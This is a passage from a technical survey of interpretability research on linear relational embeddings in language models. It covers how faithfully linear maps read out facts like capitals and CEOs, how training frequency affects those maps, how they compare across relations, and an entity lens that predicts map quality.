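| Company and CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Hernandez and colleagues report that 48% of relations have a map that is faithful for a majority of subjects. They seem to have counted only relations that score above 60%, which is 22 of the 46 with published scores. Counting every relation above 50% would give 31.

The relation between companies and their CEOs is the clearest failure. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods the researchers tried reproduced more than 6% of those answers at any layer. A linear readout can therefore miss almost all the facts that the model outputs correctly for a relation. The relations that linear methods reproduce worst mostly have people or companies as objects, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these sets of names are too large to encode linearly at a single layer. Other researchers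 have since looked for causes in the training data and in the representation of the subject.

Causality scores are higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, and average 81%. This is plausible because the edited state still passes through the model's own later layers, so an edit in roughly the right direction may be enough. On the relations the researchers examined layer by layer, the edit worked about as well as replacing s with s′ outright, and that replacement sets an upper limit on how well the edit could work.

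The two scores correlate at 0.84 across relations, which the paper presents as evidence that a map with causal influence is also faithful. Part of that agreement comes from tuning. The researchers chose β to make the two scores agree as well as possible, and chose each relation's layer and rank to maximise the causality score. The correlation is 0.58 at β = 1, and 0.74 when they choose the layer and rank to maximise faithfulness instead. Similar tuning gave correlations of 0.85 in GPT-2 XL and 0.83 in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

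The causality test also favors the linear map, because W consists of derivatives of the model's output, so a very small step along Δs should move the output towards o′ almost by construction. The test is informative because a large step still works, even with a matrix averaged over other subjects. This is good evidence that the model's answer depends on the directions the map picks out, but weaker evidence that the model computes anything like a single matrix multiplication.

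### What the matrix and the bias contribute

Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with four simpler readouts of GPT-J:

- the logit lens, applied to s
- an offset, the average of o − s over eight examples
- a linear regression from s to o, trained on eight examples
- an LRE applied to the subject's original token vector, before any layer has enriched it

The full LRE was the most faithful in all four categories of relation. The matrix is necessary, because the offset scored lower. The map also relies on enrichment, since original token vectors gave weak results. Little enrichment seems to be enough for some relations, however. In a model with 28 layers, edits worked best at layer 3 for capitals and layer 1 for official languages.

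The maps also worked about as well on subject states from a prompt that contained only the subject's name. The information they use is therefore present before the text specifies a relation. This is why one can apply an LRE to hidden states from unrelated text, a technique the paper calls the attribute lens.

The comparison with regression is less informative, because eight pairs are far too few to determine a matrix with nearly 17 million entries, whereas each Jacobian supplies a value for every entry. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave regression more data. For 28 of the same relations, they fitted each map on the correctly answered facts in three quarters of the dataset. In four newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the maps had an average faithfulness of 53 to 56% on the remaining facts. Always giving a relation's most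 common answer would have scored 20%. Linear maps can therefore recover facts in models other than GPT-J, and without the Jacobian method.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) separated the LRE's matrix from its bias, using the forty word relations that Gladkova and colleagues had compiled for word vectors. On relations between word forms in GPT-J, such as singular and plural, the matrix alone had a faithfulness of 90%, compared with 95% for the matrix and bias together. On the other relations, which concern meaning or world knowledge, the matrix alone reached 40% and the full map 61%. For things and their colours in Llama-7B, the matrix alone reached 19%, the bias added to s reached 45%, and the full map reached 70%. So part of what looks like recall of a colour comes from a constant shared by every object.

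### The drop in later layers

For athletes and their sports, the map is faithful when s comes from any layer from 7 to 17 of GPT-J, but faithfulness falls steeply in later layers. Hernandez and colleagues propose that a hidden state both holds information about the current word and prepares the prediction of the next one. On this account, late layers mainly prepare the prediction, and the model erases the subject's attributes.

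To test this, they removed the words "plays the sport of" from the prompts, so that "basketball" directly followed "LeBron James". Faithfulness then no longer fell in the late layers. This fits their explanation, but a similar result was inevitable, because without those words the subject's last token is also the final position. After the last layer, s and o are therefore the same vector, and the correct map is the identity.

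Another explanation for the original drop follows from the three-stage account of recall. By the late layers, attention heads may already have carried the sport to the final position. Changing s would then have little effect on o, so the Jacobian would shrink towards zero and the LRE would return nearly the same answer for every athlete. The sport could still be present in s, where a trained probe might find it. Hernandez and colleagues describe a similar effect when they edit a late state. The edit is weaker because later positions have already received information about the original subject from earlier layers.

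### What the tests leave out

All of these scores concern facts that the model states correctly when asked. They don't show what a map returns for a fact that the model gets wrong, doesn't have or was trained to withhold, though it always returns something. Lu and colleagues asked four models about invented subjects, for example which country a nonexistent landmark is in. The better the linear fit for a relation, the more often models made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Lu and colleagues suggest that a regular relation makes a plausible object easy to produce without any fact behind it, but they did not test this mechanism directly.

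Faithfulness is measured only on the first token of an answer, so a map can match the model without identifying the right answer. The dataset has 69 universities but only 37 different first tokens, because so many names begin with "University". Rohweder and colleagues repeated the measurement on the 2025 model OLMo-3-7B and found that it began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always returned that word would match the model on more than half of them. The 64% faithfulness for universities in GPT-J is therefore weak evidence that the map identifies the right one. The problem hardly arises for capitals, where faithfulness was 87.5% in OLMo, almost the same as in GPT-J. For fathers it was 7.5%, again close to GPT-J, even though shared first names should have made matches easier.

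Small sets of answers have a similar effect. The map from an occupation to the typical age of its members, either young or old, has a faithfulness of 68%, but guessing at random would be right half the time.

Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the rank separately for each relation, so the scores describe what a linear map can achieve under good conditions. An auditor can also choose the layer using known facts of the same relation, but has to assume that the fact in question is at that layer too.

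### A probe that matches the model's probabilities

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) replaced the Jacobian with a trained probe and used a stricter test. The probe had to reproduce the model's probabilities for all the answers on a short list, such as "past", "present" and "future", whereas faithfulness compares only the top answers.

If h is the hidden state after a sentence, the probe has a vector w and a number b for each possible answer y, and computes

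q(y) = exp(w_y · h + b_y) / (the sum of the same expression over all answers)

They then asked the model itself about the sentence, recorded its probabilities p(y), and trained the probe to make the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two as small as possible:

KL = sum over y of p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical. If the model gives "past" 90% and "present" 10%, and the probe gives them 80% and 20%, the top answers agree but the divergence is about 0.04.

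Their relations are properties of whole sentences: the language, the tense, whether a sentence states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. They trained on several thousand sentences per property and tested on others. In the middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the probe's top answers agreed closely with the model's, with F1 scores (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.98 for language, 0.95 for tense, 0.94 for truth and 0.88 for opinion. The divergences were between 0.02 and 0.10. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the score for language was only 0.62, with a divergence of 2.19. The probe did no better than chance on opinion, but its scores for tense and truth were still at least 0.90.

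Linearity also depended on the layer. The probe could read language and tense from early layers, but it read truth and opinion most easily from the middle ones. Rephrasing the question had mixed effects. When the question about a sentence's language was in Italian instead of English, Llama's agreement fell by about 7 points. Gemma's fell by about 12 with Italian or Spanish. Llama's scores for truth hardly changed when the permitted answers were "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No" instead of "True" and "False", but Gemma's varied considerably, mostly in the early layers. Hernandez and colleagues had found almost no effect of phrasing in GPT-J, where faithfulness stayed between 84 and 87% across four ways of asking for a capital. However, they used only English and changed only the wording around the subject.

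Valer and colleagues also ran the LRE method on the same tasks. It came close to their probe only for truth, and they conclude that it misses linear structure that their probe detects. The comparison favours the probe because it had thousands of training sentences, while the LRE had five examples. The LRE also needed a different prompt. With that prompt, Llama mostly answered "False" to the question about opinions, and Gemma mostly answered "Arabic" or "Swahili" to the one about languages. Still, a weak LRE score is not enough to conclude that a property is absent or non-linear.

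A probe trained on this much data might learn the task by itself. To check this, Valer and colleagues trained probes on hidden states assigned to the wrong sentences, and these performed far worse. The original probe also matched Llama's answers about opinions with a score of 0.88, even though those answers matched the human labels poorly, at 0.63. The probe had therefore picked up the model's judgements, including many of its mistakes.

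### Models with the same outputs

If linear structure varies between models, it might be an accident of how each model arranges its vectors. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) studied mathematically whether two models that assign the same next-token probabilities after every text must agree on which relations are linear.

A simple case shows why they might. Let f(x) be the last-layer state after text x, and g(y) the unembedding row of token y, so that the token's score is f(x) · g(y). A second model could have the states Mf(x), where M is an invertible matrix, and rows g(y) altered to compensate, so that all scores stay the same. Suppose the first model represents a question q linearly. This means that the state after a text s followed by q is an affine function of the state after s alone:

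f(s, q) = Af(s) + a

Writing f̃ for the states of the second model and substituting f̃ = Mf gives

f̃(s, q) = MAM⁻¹f̃(s) + Ma

This function is also affine, with a different matrix. The same argument works in the other direction, so either both models represent the question linearly or neither does.

The harder step is to show that two models with equal outputs must be related by such a matrix. Earlier research had proved this for models whose vectors have the same length and span all available dimensions. Marconato and colleagues drop both conditions, but their matrix relates only the parts of the states that affect the output. The other parts can differ in any way, so a relation that is linear only because of them need not be linear in the second model.

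Real models never have exactly equal outputs, and nearly equal outputs do not guarantee similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives an example of two models whose output distributions have a small KL divergence but whose representations are very different. The theorem also covers only last-layer states. Hernandez and colleagues took their subject states from much earlier, often before layer 10, and equal outputs put no such constraint on what a model computes there. Two models could give identical answers about every capital even if a matrix might recover "Warsaw" from the state at "Poland" in only one of them.

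## How training frequency affects the linear fit

In GPT-J, a linear map reproduces 88% of the model's answers about capitals but only 6% of its answers about CEOs. One possible reason is that training text mentions countries together with their capitals far more often than companies together with their CEOs. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Linear structure of relations forms in LMs’ hidden representations*, tested this idea by comparing the quality of the maps with counts from the training data. (Jack Merullo also led the earlier study of offset vectors, with different co-authors.)

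### Counting facts in the training data

Few developers publish their training data, so the researchers had a narrow choice of models. They used two versions of OLMo, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, because its developer has released the training text and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They also used GPT-J, whose training text, the Pile, is public.

The researchers counted a co-occurrence whenever the subject and object of a fact appeared in the same training sequence, the stretch of text that a model processes at one time. A football report that mentions both Poland and Warsaw counts, even if it doesn't say that Warsaw is the capital. Earlier research had found this to be a good substitute for counting statements of the fact. For OLMo, they searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names, which took 900 processors about a day. They searched batch by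 batch, so they could tell how often each pair had appeared in OLMo's training data by any given checkpoint. They didn't have GPT-J's batches, so they counted co-occurrences within whole documents of the Pile instead. This gives slightly higher numbers, but the two methods agreed closely when they tried both on OLMo's data.

The experiment covered 25 of the 26 factual relations in the dataset from Hernandez and colleagues, leaving out the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its answers are "Antarctica". The researchers fitted an LRE for each relation at eight OLMo checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens, again averaging over eight examples. Unlike Hernandez and colleagues, they also used examples that the model answered incorrectly, which let them keep the same eight examples at every checkpoint. The resulting maps were as good as those from correct examples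 only.

The main measure of the maps was their causality score, because early checkpoints may give the same answer to almost every question, which can make faithfulness misleadingly high.

### More co-occurrences, better maps

A relation's causality score correlated strongly with how often its subjects and objects co-occurred on average (0.82). The correlation was weaker for the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) and of the objects alone (0.59), so co-occurrence seems to matter more than the frequency of either one. A correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variation between relations unexplained.

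Merullo, Smith and colleagues treated a causality score above 90% as nearly perfect. They then looked for the average number of co-occurrences beyond which relations reached that level on average:

| Model | Co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

(The study's abstract swaps the rounded figures for GPT-J and OLMo-7B.) The two larger models needed fewer co-occurrences than the small one, but three models are too few to establish an effect of model size.

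The thresholds held at every stage of training. OLMo-7B had good maps for the most common relations at the first checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens, or about 2% of the total. If the pairs of a relation co-occur 100,000 times on average over the whole training run, spaced evenly, they reach about 2,000 by that checkpoint. Pairs that co-occur 2,000 times in total reach that count only at the end. This suggests that common relations become linear earlier simply because the model reaches the necessary count sooner. However, the experiments did not control when facts appeared, so they don't show whether a map would survive if the model saw a fact 2,000 times early on and never again.

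Linear structure also forms below the thresholds. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, but 44% of the edits computed from OLMo-7B's map for that relation succeeded. With five solved examples in the prompt, the model gave the right constellation 84% of the time, so it could recall many facts that the map did not capture. For countries and their typical foods, edits succeeded more often than the model answered correctly during part of the training run. At one point, 65% of edits succeeded while the model's accuracy was only 42%. Such gaps between edit success and accuracy narrowed as training continued, and averaged 11 percentage points by the end.

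### What the averages leave open

These results all compare whole relations, and an average can hide large differences between facts. Suppose a relation has ten pairs, and one co-occurs 20,000 times while each of the others co-occurs 10 times. The average is 2,009, just above the threshold for OLMo-7B, although nine of the ten facts are rare. The map might work for all ten facts or only for the common one.

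Frequency may also not be the cause. Among the relations the study highlights, the best maps are for countries and their largest cities or currencies, and the worst are for CEOs and constellations. These relations also differ in the number of possible answers, which Hernandez and colleagues had suggested as the reason for poor maps. Separating the two explanations would require training models on the same relation at different frequencies. Rohweder and colleagues have since predicted the quality of a map from the subject's hidden state, without using counts from the training data.

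Frequency counts, including the figure of 2,000 for OLMo-7B, depend on how mentions are counted. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) annotated all of English Wikipedia so that "the Buffalo Bills", "the Bills" and "the team" count as mentions of the same football team. A search for names misses many of these references and can include wrong ones, such as mentions of the city of Buffalo. For 66 to 80% of the entities tested, the *LMEnt* index found more correct mentions than a search for names did.

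### Estimating frequency from the maps

If frequent facts produce good maps, the quality of a map might reveal how often a model saw certain names in training. This would be useful for models whose weights are public but whose training data are not. Merullo, Smith and colleagues tried to estimate this frequency with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (100 in this case). They fitted it on some relations and tested it on others.

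One version of the forest received only the model's accuracy on a fact and the probability it gave the correct answer. Another also received measures of the linear map, including its faithfulness and causality score. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true number, so for a name that occurs 1,600 times, they would accept any estimate from 160 to 16,000.

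With the measures of the map, about 70% of the estimates of object frequency for OLMo-7B were correct, roughly 30 percentage points more than without them. The measures also reduced the average error from 4.2 to 2.1 on a natural logarithmic scale, or from a factor of almost 70 to a factor of about eight. They helped much less with estimating how often a subject and object occurred together. The error fell only from a factor of ten to a factor of seven, and the results were barely better than always guessing the average.

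The more realistic test was to fit the forest on one model and apply it to another, as an auditor would have to do. The share of estimates within a factor of ten was as follows:

| What the forest estimated | With the map | Without the map | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, fitted on OLMo, tested on GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Objects, fitted on GPT-J, tested on OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
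| Pairs, fitted on OLMo, tested on GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Pairs, fitted on GPT-J, tested on OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The higher percentages for pairs are misleading, because most pairs have similar counts and the average is already a good guess. Only the first row shows a large improvement, and even there the results varied by about 12 points. In the GPT-J examples, the forest estimated 57,867 occurrences of "Brown University" (the true count was 80,660), 68,523 of "Rupee" (36,055) and 575 of "Jensen Huang" (1,603). Constellations transferred especially poorly.

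An auditor could use this method to judge whether a name was common or rare in undisclosed training data, but would need the correct answers to compute the measures. The auditor would also need the approximate size of the training set, because the researchers scaled their estimates by the ratio of the two models' training tokens. They suggest that the presence of certain maps could show whether a model had trained on a particular kind of text, such as Java code, though they did not test this.

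The method can't show that a particular document was in the training data. It also can't show that a fact was absent, because the researchers only used names and pairs that occurred more than once, so the forest never had to distinguish rare items from unseen ones. The method in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) can recognise unseen tokens, because the vectors for those tokens keep the length they had before training. But it also gives only a rough estimate for tokens the model did see, and it applies to single tokens, not facts.

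### Rare facts in an audit

The results for whole relations suggest that linear readouts will work worst on rare facts. This is an inference, because Merullo, Smith and colleagues did not compare rare and common facts within a relation. Auditors will often be looking for rare facts, such as a private person's address or some hazardous technical details, which may appear in only a few documents.

The inference is stronger if the whole relation is rare, as with constellations. If only the subject is rare, the auditor can still fit a map on well-known examples. For instance, the auditor could use celebrities to fit a map from people to their birthplaces, then apply it to someone obscure. This would work if the model stores the obscure person's birthplace in the same form, but measuring faithfulness on celebrities doesn't test that. A direct test would group people by how often they appear with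 their birthplaces in the training data and measure faithfulness for each group. It would have to include only birthplaces that the model states correctly, because otherwise a low score could mean either a poor map or a missing fact.

Gottesman and colleagues provide much of what such a test would need. They trained 12 small models on their annotated Wikipedia and released about 4,000 checkpoints, with a record of which entities each model saw at each step. So far they have studied the models' answers, not linear maps. In their largest model, with 1 billion parameters, accuracy depended more closely on how often the subject and answer co-occurred than on how often either appeared alone or how many people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. This matches the pattern for linear maps.

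Frequency alone did not determine which facts the model learned, though. It learned 8% of the rarest facts (one to ten co-occurrences) and forgot 5.2% of the most frequent ones (more than 1,000). At any given frequency, the model learned the largest share of facts in the last part of training, although the peak came earlier for some relations, such as a person's religion. That differs from the finding that linear maps depend on the number of co-occurrences and not on the stage of training. The two studies measure different things, so both could be right, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a fact's count alone determines whether a model knows it.

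How the training text refers to the subject and answer may also matter. Among facts with more than 1,000 co-occurrences, those the model got right had a higher share of passages that named both, rather than using a pronoun or description for either. Gottesman and colleagues did not vary the wording of the training text to test whether this was the cause.

A model can also contain a rare fact that it fails to state. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They considered a fact encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original article up to the point where the answer appears. To count as recalled, the model also had to answer four ordinary questions about the fact, two of which ran in reverse, from object to subject. They compared rare facts, from the least viewed fifth of pages, with popular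 facts, from the most viewed fifth. Google's Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning first, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting it reason before answering recovered another 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

These rare facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data, so the figures may not apply to a detail that appeared once on an obscure website. The figures suggest that the usual tests of linear maps, which cover only facts the model states correctly, leave out many rare facts that the model has encoded.

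False positives are a further risk for rare subjects in highly linear relations. When Lu and colleagues asked four models about real subjects, the more linear the relation was, the more often wrong answers were of the right type (correlations between 0.75 and 0.82). For example, a wrong answer about a landmark's country would usually be a real country, whereas a wrong answer about someone's father was often an invented name. They did not apply their fitted maps to unknown subjects, but a map for countries would probably also return a plausible country for an obscure landmark, and an auditor could easily mistake that answer for stored knowledge.

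After unlearning, a failed readout of a rare fact is especially hard to interpret. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) reports that rare knowledge is easier to remove than frequent knowledge, both in GPT-2 models trained on invented biographies and in OLMo-7B. If a linear map fails to recover a rare fact, the unlearning may have worked, or the map may never have been able to read the fact. Applying the same map to the model from before unlearning can help distinguish the two. If the map failed there too, its failure after unlearning doesn't show whether the fact is gone.

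## Whether the fit belongs to the relation or to the subject

A map fitted on countries and capitals might encode something more general than "capital of", such as any city associated with a country. Or the hidden state at "Poland" might make "Warsaw" so prominent that many different readouts would recover it. Either would explain why the map works for capitals even if it doesn't detect capitals specifically.

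### Applying each map to other relations

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, fitted a map for each relation and then applied every map to the subjects of every other relation. They call this cross-evaluation. The results form a square table with one row for each map and one column for each relation:

F(j, l) = the share of relation l's subjects for which relation j's map gives the correct object

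The diagonal, where j = l, contains the usual scores. If every map encoded only its own relation, the other entries would be close to zero. (Christ and colleagues also call these scores faithfulness, but they compare the map's top token with the correct object. Hernandez and colleagues compared it with the model's own answer.)

In GPT-J, most maps for the 47 relations from Hernandez and colleagues worked best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on another. Some of these overlaps are trivial. For example, the map from a word to its first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because a superlative often starts with the same token as its adjective.

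Three relations link a personal characteristic, a university degree or an occupation to the gender that the model associates with it, and their maps were interchangeable. Each map scored about 0.65 on all three relations, and the occupation map did better on characteristics than the map fitted on characteristics. These scores are unimpressive because the only possible answers are "man" and "woman", so guessing would be right about half the time, and each relation has between 19 and 38 subjects.

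The clearer evidence comes from a larger set of 79 relations, which Christ and colleagues designed to overlap. In this table, the maps formed blocks. Maps in the same block worked for each other's subjects, and they scored zero on relations outside the block that had no property in common with theirs. One block contained relations whose objects are countries, such as the country of a landmark and the country where people mainly speak a language. Another contained antonyms of adjectives and nouns. In a third, the map only had to copy part of the subject's name, as with theorems and the mathematicians they are named after. The same kind of block structure appeared in Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

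Some of the expected blocks did not form. The maps for relations about age did not work for each other. The gender relations split into two groups, one for occupations, degrees and characteristics, and the other for named people, such as authors and athletes. A model may therefore not represent a property in a single way, even when researchers describe several relations as sharing it.

Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps are "property extractors". On this view, the map for a city's country and the map for a first name's country of origin both extract "country", whatever the subject is. The blocks support this, but most of these subjects have only one obvious country. The experiment doesn't show what a map would return for a person born in one country and living in another.

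### Compressing 47 maps

At 4,096 × 4,096 entries each, the 47 maps for GPT-J have about 788 million parameters. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a single tensor network, which takes a vector for the relation and produces the matrix for that relation. It contains three matrices that reduce the subject, relation and object vectors to a few dimensions, and a small three-dimensional array that combines them. If the reduced vectors have a, b and c dimensions, the number of parameters is

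4,096(a + b + c) + abc

One size they tried, a = c = 100 and b = 8, has 931,968 parameters. At this size, every relation's matrix is a weighted sum of the same eight 100-by-100 matrices, placed between two larger matrices that all relations share.

Networks with fewer than a million parameters reproduced the facts better than separately trained low-rank matrices did. They also beat maps computed from the Jacobian at eight examples, which had an average faithfulness of 0.41, but this comparison favors the networks because they were trained directly on the correct answers. On facts left out of training, the networks did at least as well as always guessing the most common answer in 34 of the 47 relations. On the larger set of relations, they averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the most common answer. The networks do compress the facts, but the evidence for this is stronger for facts in the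 training set than for new ones.

Overlap between relations explains only part of the compression, because few of the original 47 maps are interchangeable. Christ and colleagues infer that the maps also share some structure that cross-evaluation doesn't reveal.

If that structure were general, the network should produce a map for a relation it had never trained on. Christ and colleagues tested this by holding out a quarter of the relations. The network did better than always guessing the most common answer on 15 of 20 held-out relations, but it produced good maps only for relations so similar to one in the training set that the existing map would have worked just as well.

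By contrast, on a set of 50 arithmetic relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3", the maps for held-out relations had an average faithfulness of 0.96. The network is linear in the relation's vector, so a relation whose vector lies halfway between those of two others gets a matrix halfway between theirs. That could work for "plus 7" if its vector lies between those for "plus 6" and "plus 8", but no relation obviously lies between "capital" and "currency". When Christ and colleagues replaced the relation vectors with random ones, the network still memorised its training examples but did far worse on new ones.

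### Predicting the fit from the subject

Rohweder and colleagues started from the subject instead, hypothesizing that a map works for a relation if the subject's hidden state already makes the answer prominent before the text mentions the relation. To measure this, they built an entity lens by adapting the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which averages derivatives over many kinds of text.

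To read the state for one country, they put other countries into the prompt "{} is known for". For each of these reference countries i, they computed the Jacobian Jᵢ of the final state with respect to the subject's state sᵢ at layer 17. If sₑ is the state of the country they want to read, the contrastive version of the lens is

CEL(e) = average over i of Jᵢ(sₑ − sᵢ)

and the non-contrastive version is

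NEL(e) = average over i of Jᵢsₑ

The unembedding then turns the result into token scores. The contrastive version should favour tokens that distinguish the subject from the references, such as "Kremlin" for Russia, over tokens they share, such as "Europe". Neither version uses a bias term, a prompt, or any objects from the relation.

The researchers then asked the model a question about the relation, with eight solved examples, and looked up the rank of its answer in the entity lens. The score for a relation is

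A = −(median over subjects of log₁₀ of the rank)

so a median rank of 1 gives 0, and a median rank of 1,000 gives −3. Converted back into ranks, some of the results for OLMo-3-7B look like this:

| Relation | Subjects per object | Typical rank in the contrastive lens | Faithfulness of the LRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and country | 1.3 | 3 | 89% |
| Country and capital | 1.0 | 7 | 88% |
| Athlete and sport | 63.6 | 17 | 95% |
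| Landmark and continent | 189.4 | 270 | 92% |
| Person and father | 1.0 | 5,100 | 7% |
| Person and university | 1.3 | 24,000 | 59% |
| Company and CEO | 1.0 | 32,000 | 5% |

Across 28 relations, the score had a Spearman correlation of 0.7355 with the LRE's faithfulness. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical. All 28 relations have named subjects, since "is known for" makes little sense after a verb or an adjective.

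Several simpler explanations did not account for the result. Controlling for the number of subjects per object, which might make some relations easier, raised the correlation slightly, to 0.757. Controlling for how likely the model is to produce each answer token in general gave 0.755. Leaving out relations about one type of subject at a time, such as people, gave correlations between 0.696 and 0.799.

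The prediction fails for several relations in the table. The LRE for continents is much more faithful than the lens suggests, because there are so few continents that a map can pick the right one even when it isn't prominent. The LREs for fathers and CEOs are even less faithful than predicted, and in both relations almost every subject has its own object. The faithfulness of the LRE for universities depends heavily on the shared first token "University", so it isn't a clear exception to this pattern.

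With only 28 relations, two faulty ones can also change the result a lot. The LREs for presidents' birth and election years at first appeared perfectly faithful because they and the model were both predicting the space before the year. Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, which lowered these scores to 74 and 79%. Without this correction, the overall correlation would have been 0.416.

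They also checked whether the lens measures prominence, using a test that doesn't involve the lens. They let the model continue two neutral openings about each subject and recorded whether the correct object appeared in the text. The country appeared for 96% of cities, the capital for 29% of countries, and the father for 11% of people. Across 14 relations, these rates correlated at 0.57 with how often the object was among the lens's top five tokens, which moderately supports the lens as a measure of prominence.

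The contrastive lens works less well when the reference subjects resemble the subject being tested. For 61 French speakers, "French" had a median rank of 47 when the references were eight people with other native languages. It fell to 665 when the references were eight French speakers, because the subtraction removed what they had in common with the subject. With the non-contrastive lens, the median rank hardly changed, at 64 and 55.

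### Other models and other predictors

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the comparison on six more models. They also tried the plain logit lens on the subject's state. The table gives each readout's correlation with faithfulness:

| Model | Contrastive entity lens | Non-contrastive entity lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
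| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |

The entity lens predicts faithfulness in every model, but it does so best in OLMo, the study's main model. The logit lens does better than the entity lens in GPT-J and Qwen3 8B. That weakens the case for the entity lens as a tool but not for the hypothesis, because neither lens uses the relation.

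The results depend heavily on the wording of the neutral prompt. In Qwen3 8B, the contrastive lens at first had a correlation of only 0.34. Adding a line break before the prompt raised it to 0.66, apparently because states at the first position of a text are unusually large. Other openings gave correlations from 0.24 to 0.73. The researchers added the line break in four of the seven models, and in Qwen3 8B they added it after seeing a poor result, so the figures for those models may be somewhat inflated.

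Because OLMo's training data is public, the lens could be compared with frequency as a predictor of faithfulness. The lens had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, compared with 0.57 for object frequency, 0.46 for how often the subject and object appeared in the same document, and 0.14 for subject frequency. In the earlier study of OLMo and GPT-J, co-occurrence predicted better than object frequency, but that study mainly used the causality score and counted training sequences instead of whole documents. The lens and frequency explanations are also compatible, since frequent co-occurrence may be what makes an object prominent in the subject's state.

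### Swapping matrices between relations

An LRE has the form βWs + b, where βWs is the matrix term and b is the bias. Rohweder and colleagues combined the bias of one relation with the matrix of another. If the bias determines which relation the map computes, the combination should still give the answer for the relation that supplied the bias.

This test needs two relations with the same subjects but different answers. The researchers used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia and Turkey, and for which OLMo answered both questions correctly. They also used 24 athletes, with their sports and playing positions. The table gives the number of correct answers for each combination:

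| Bias from | Subjects | Own matrix | Other relation's matrix | Entity lens as matrix term | Bias alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

With the matrix for largest cities swapped in, the map still produced 12 capitals, including 11 of the 12 it had produced with its own matrix. The bias produced none, either alone or combined with the entity lens for a different subject. So for these pairs, the bias mostly supplies the relation and the matrix term supplies the subject.

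An invented example shows how adding the two terms can select an answer. The matrix term for Australia gives "kangaroo" a score of 6, "Sydney" 5 and "Canberra" 4. The bias for capitals adds −4, 1 and 3, so the totals are 2, 6 and 7, and the answer is "Canberra". If the bias for largest cities adds −4, 3 and 1 instead, the totals are 2, 8 and 5, and the answer is "Sydney". The matrix term is the same in both cases and only has to reflect what the model associates with Australia.

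The maps' errors are consistent with this. OLMo recalled all 22 capitals, but the map for capitals missed ten. It returned "Paris" for Morocco and Ivory Coast, "Geneva" for Switzerland, and the country's own name for Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam. Apparently, the map can return a strongly associated word even when it is the wrong answer. The map got seven of the nine countries from the original dataset right, but only five of the 13 that the researchers had added, which appear less often in text.

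However, the matrix and the bias don't have fully separate roles. The bias for capitals produced only six correct capitals when combined with a matrix from a prompt about currencies. The matrices for capitals and largest cities may be interchangeable because those relations are so similar. In the earlier tests on GPT-J, the matrix alone was also enough for most answers about word forms, so the bias can't be supplying the relation there.

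The experiment is also small. Only two pairs of relations were suitable, and the researchers chose β = 3 after looking at an earlier version with many of the same subjects. The result for the swapped matrix was fairly stable when they estimated the bias from 500 different sets of reference subjects. On average, the map produced 10.7 capitals with its own matrix and 9.7 with the swapped one. Mothers and fathers would have been a harder test, because both answers are people's names, but the LREs for those relations almost never work.

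### First tokens and namesakes

The entity lens predicts which relations have good maps much better than it predicts which facts a map will get right. Within single relations, Rohweder and colleagues compared each answer's rank in the lens with its rank in the LRE and found correlations from −0.40 to 0.66, with a median of 0.24. They attribute these low values mainly to flaws in the dataset from Hernandez and colleagues, which much LRE research uses.

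One flaw is scoring by first token alone, which affects more than the universities relation. Rohweder and colleagues counted how many of a relation's objects share their first token with another object. The proportion was 61% for mothers, 58% for fathers and 45% for universities, and it exceeded 25% in six of the 47 relations. Scoring by first token can also mark a correct answer wrong, because "Delhi" doesn't match "New Delhi", and "Sao Paulo" without the accent doesn't match "São Paulo".

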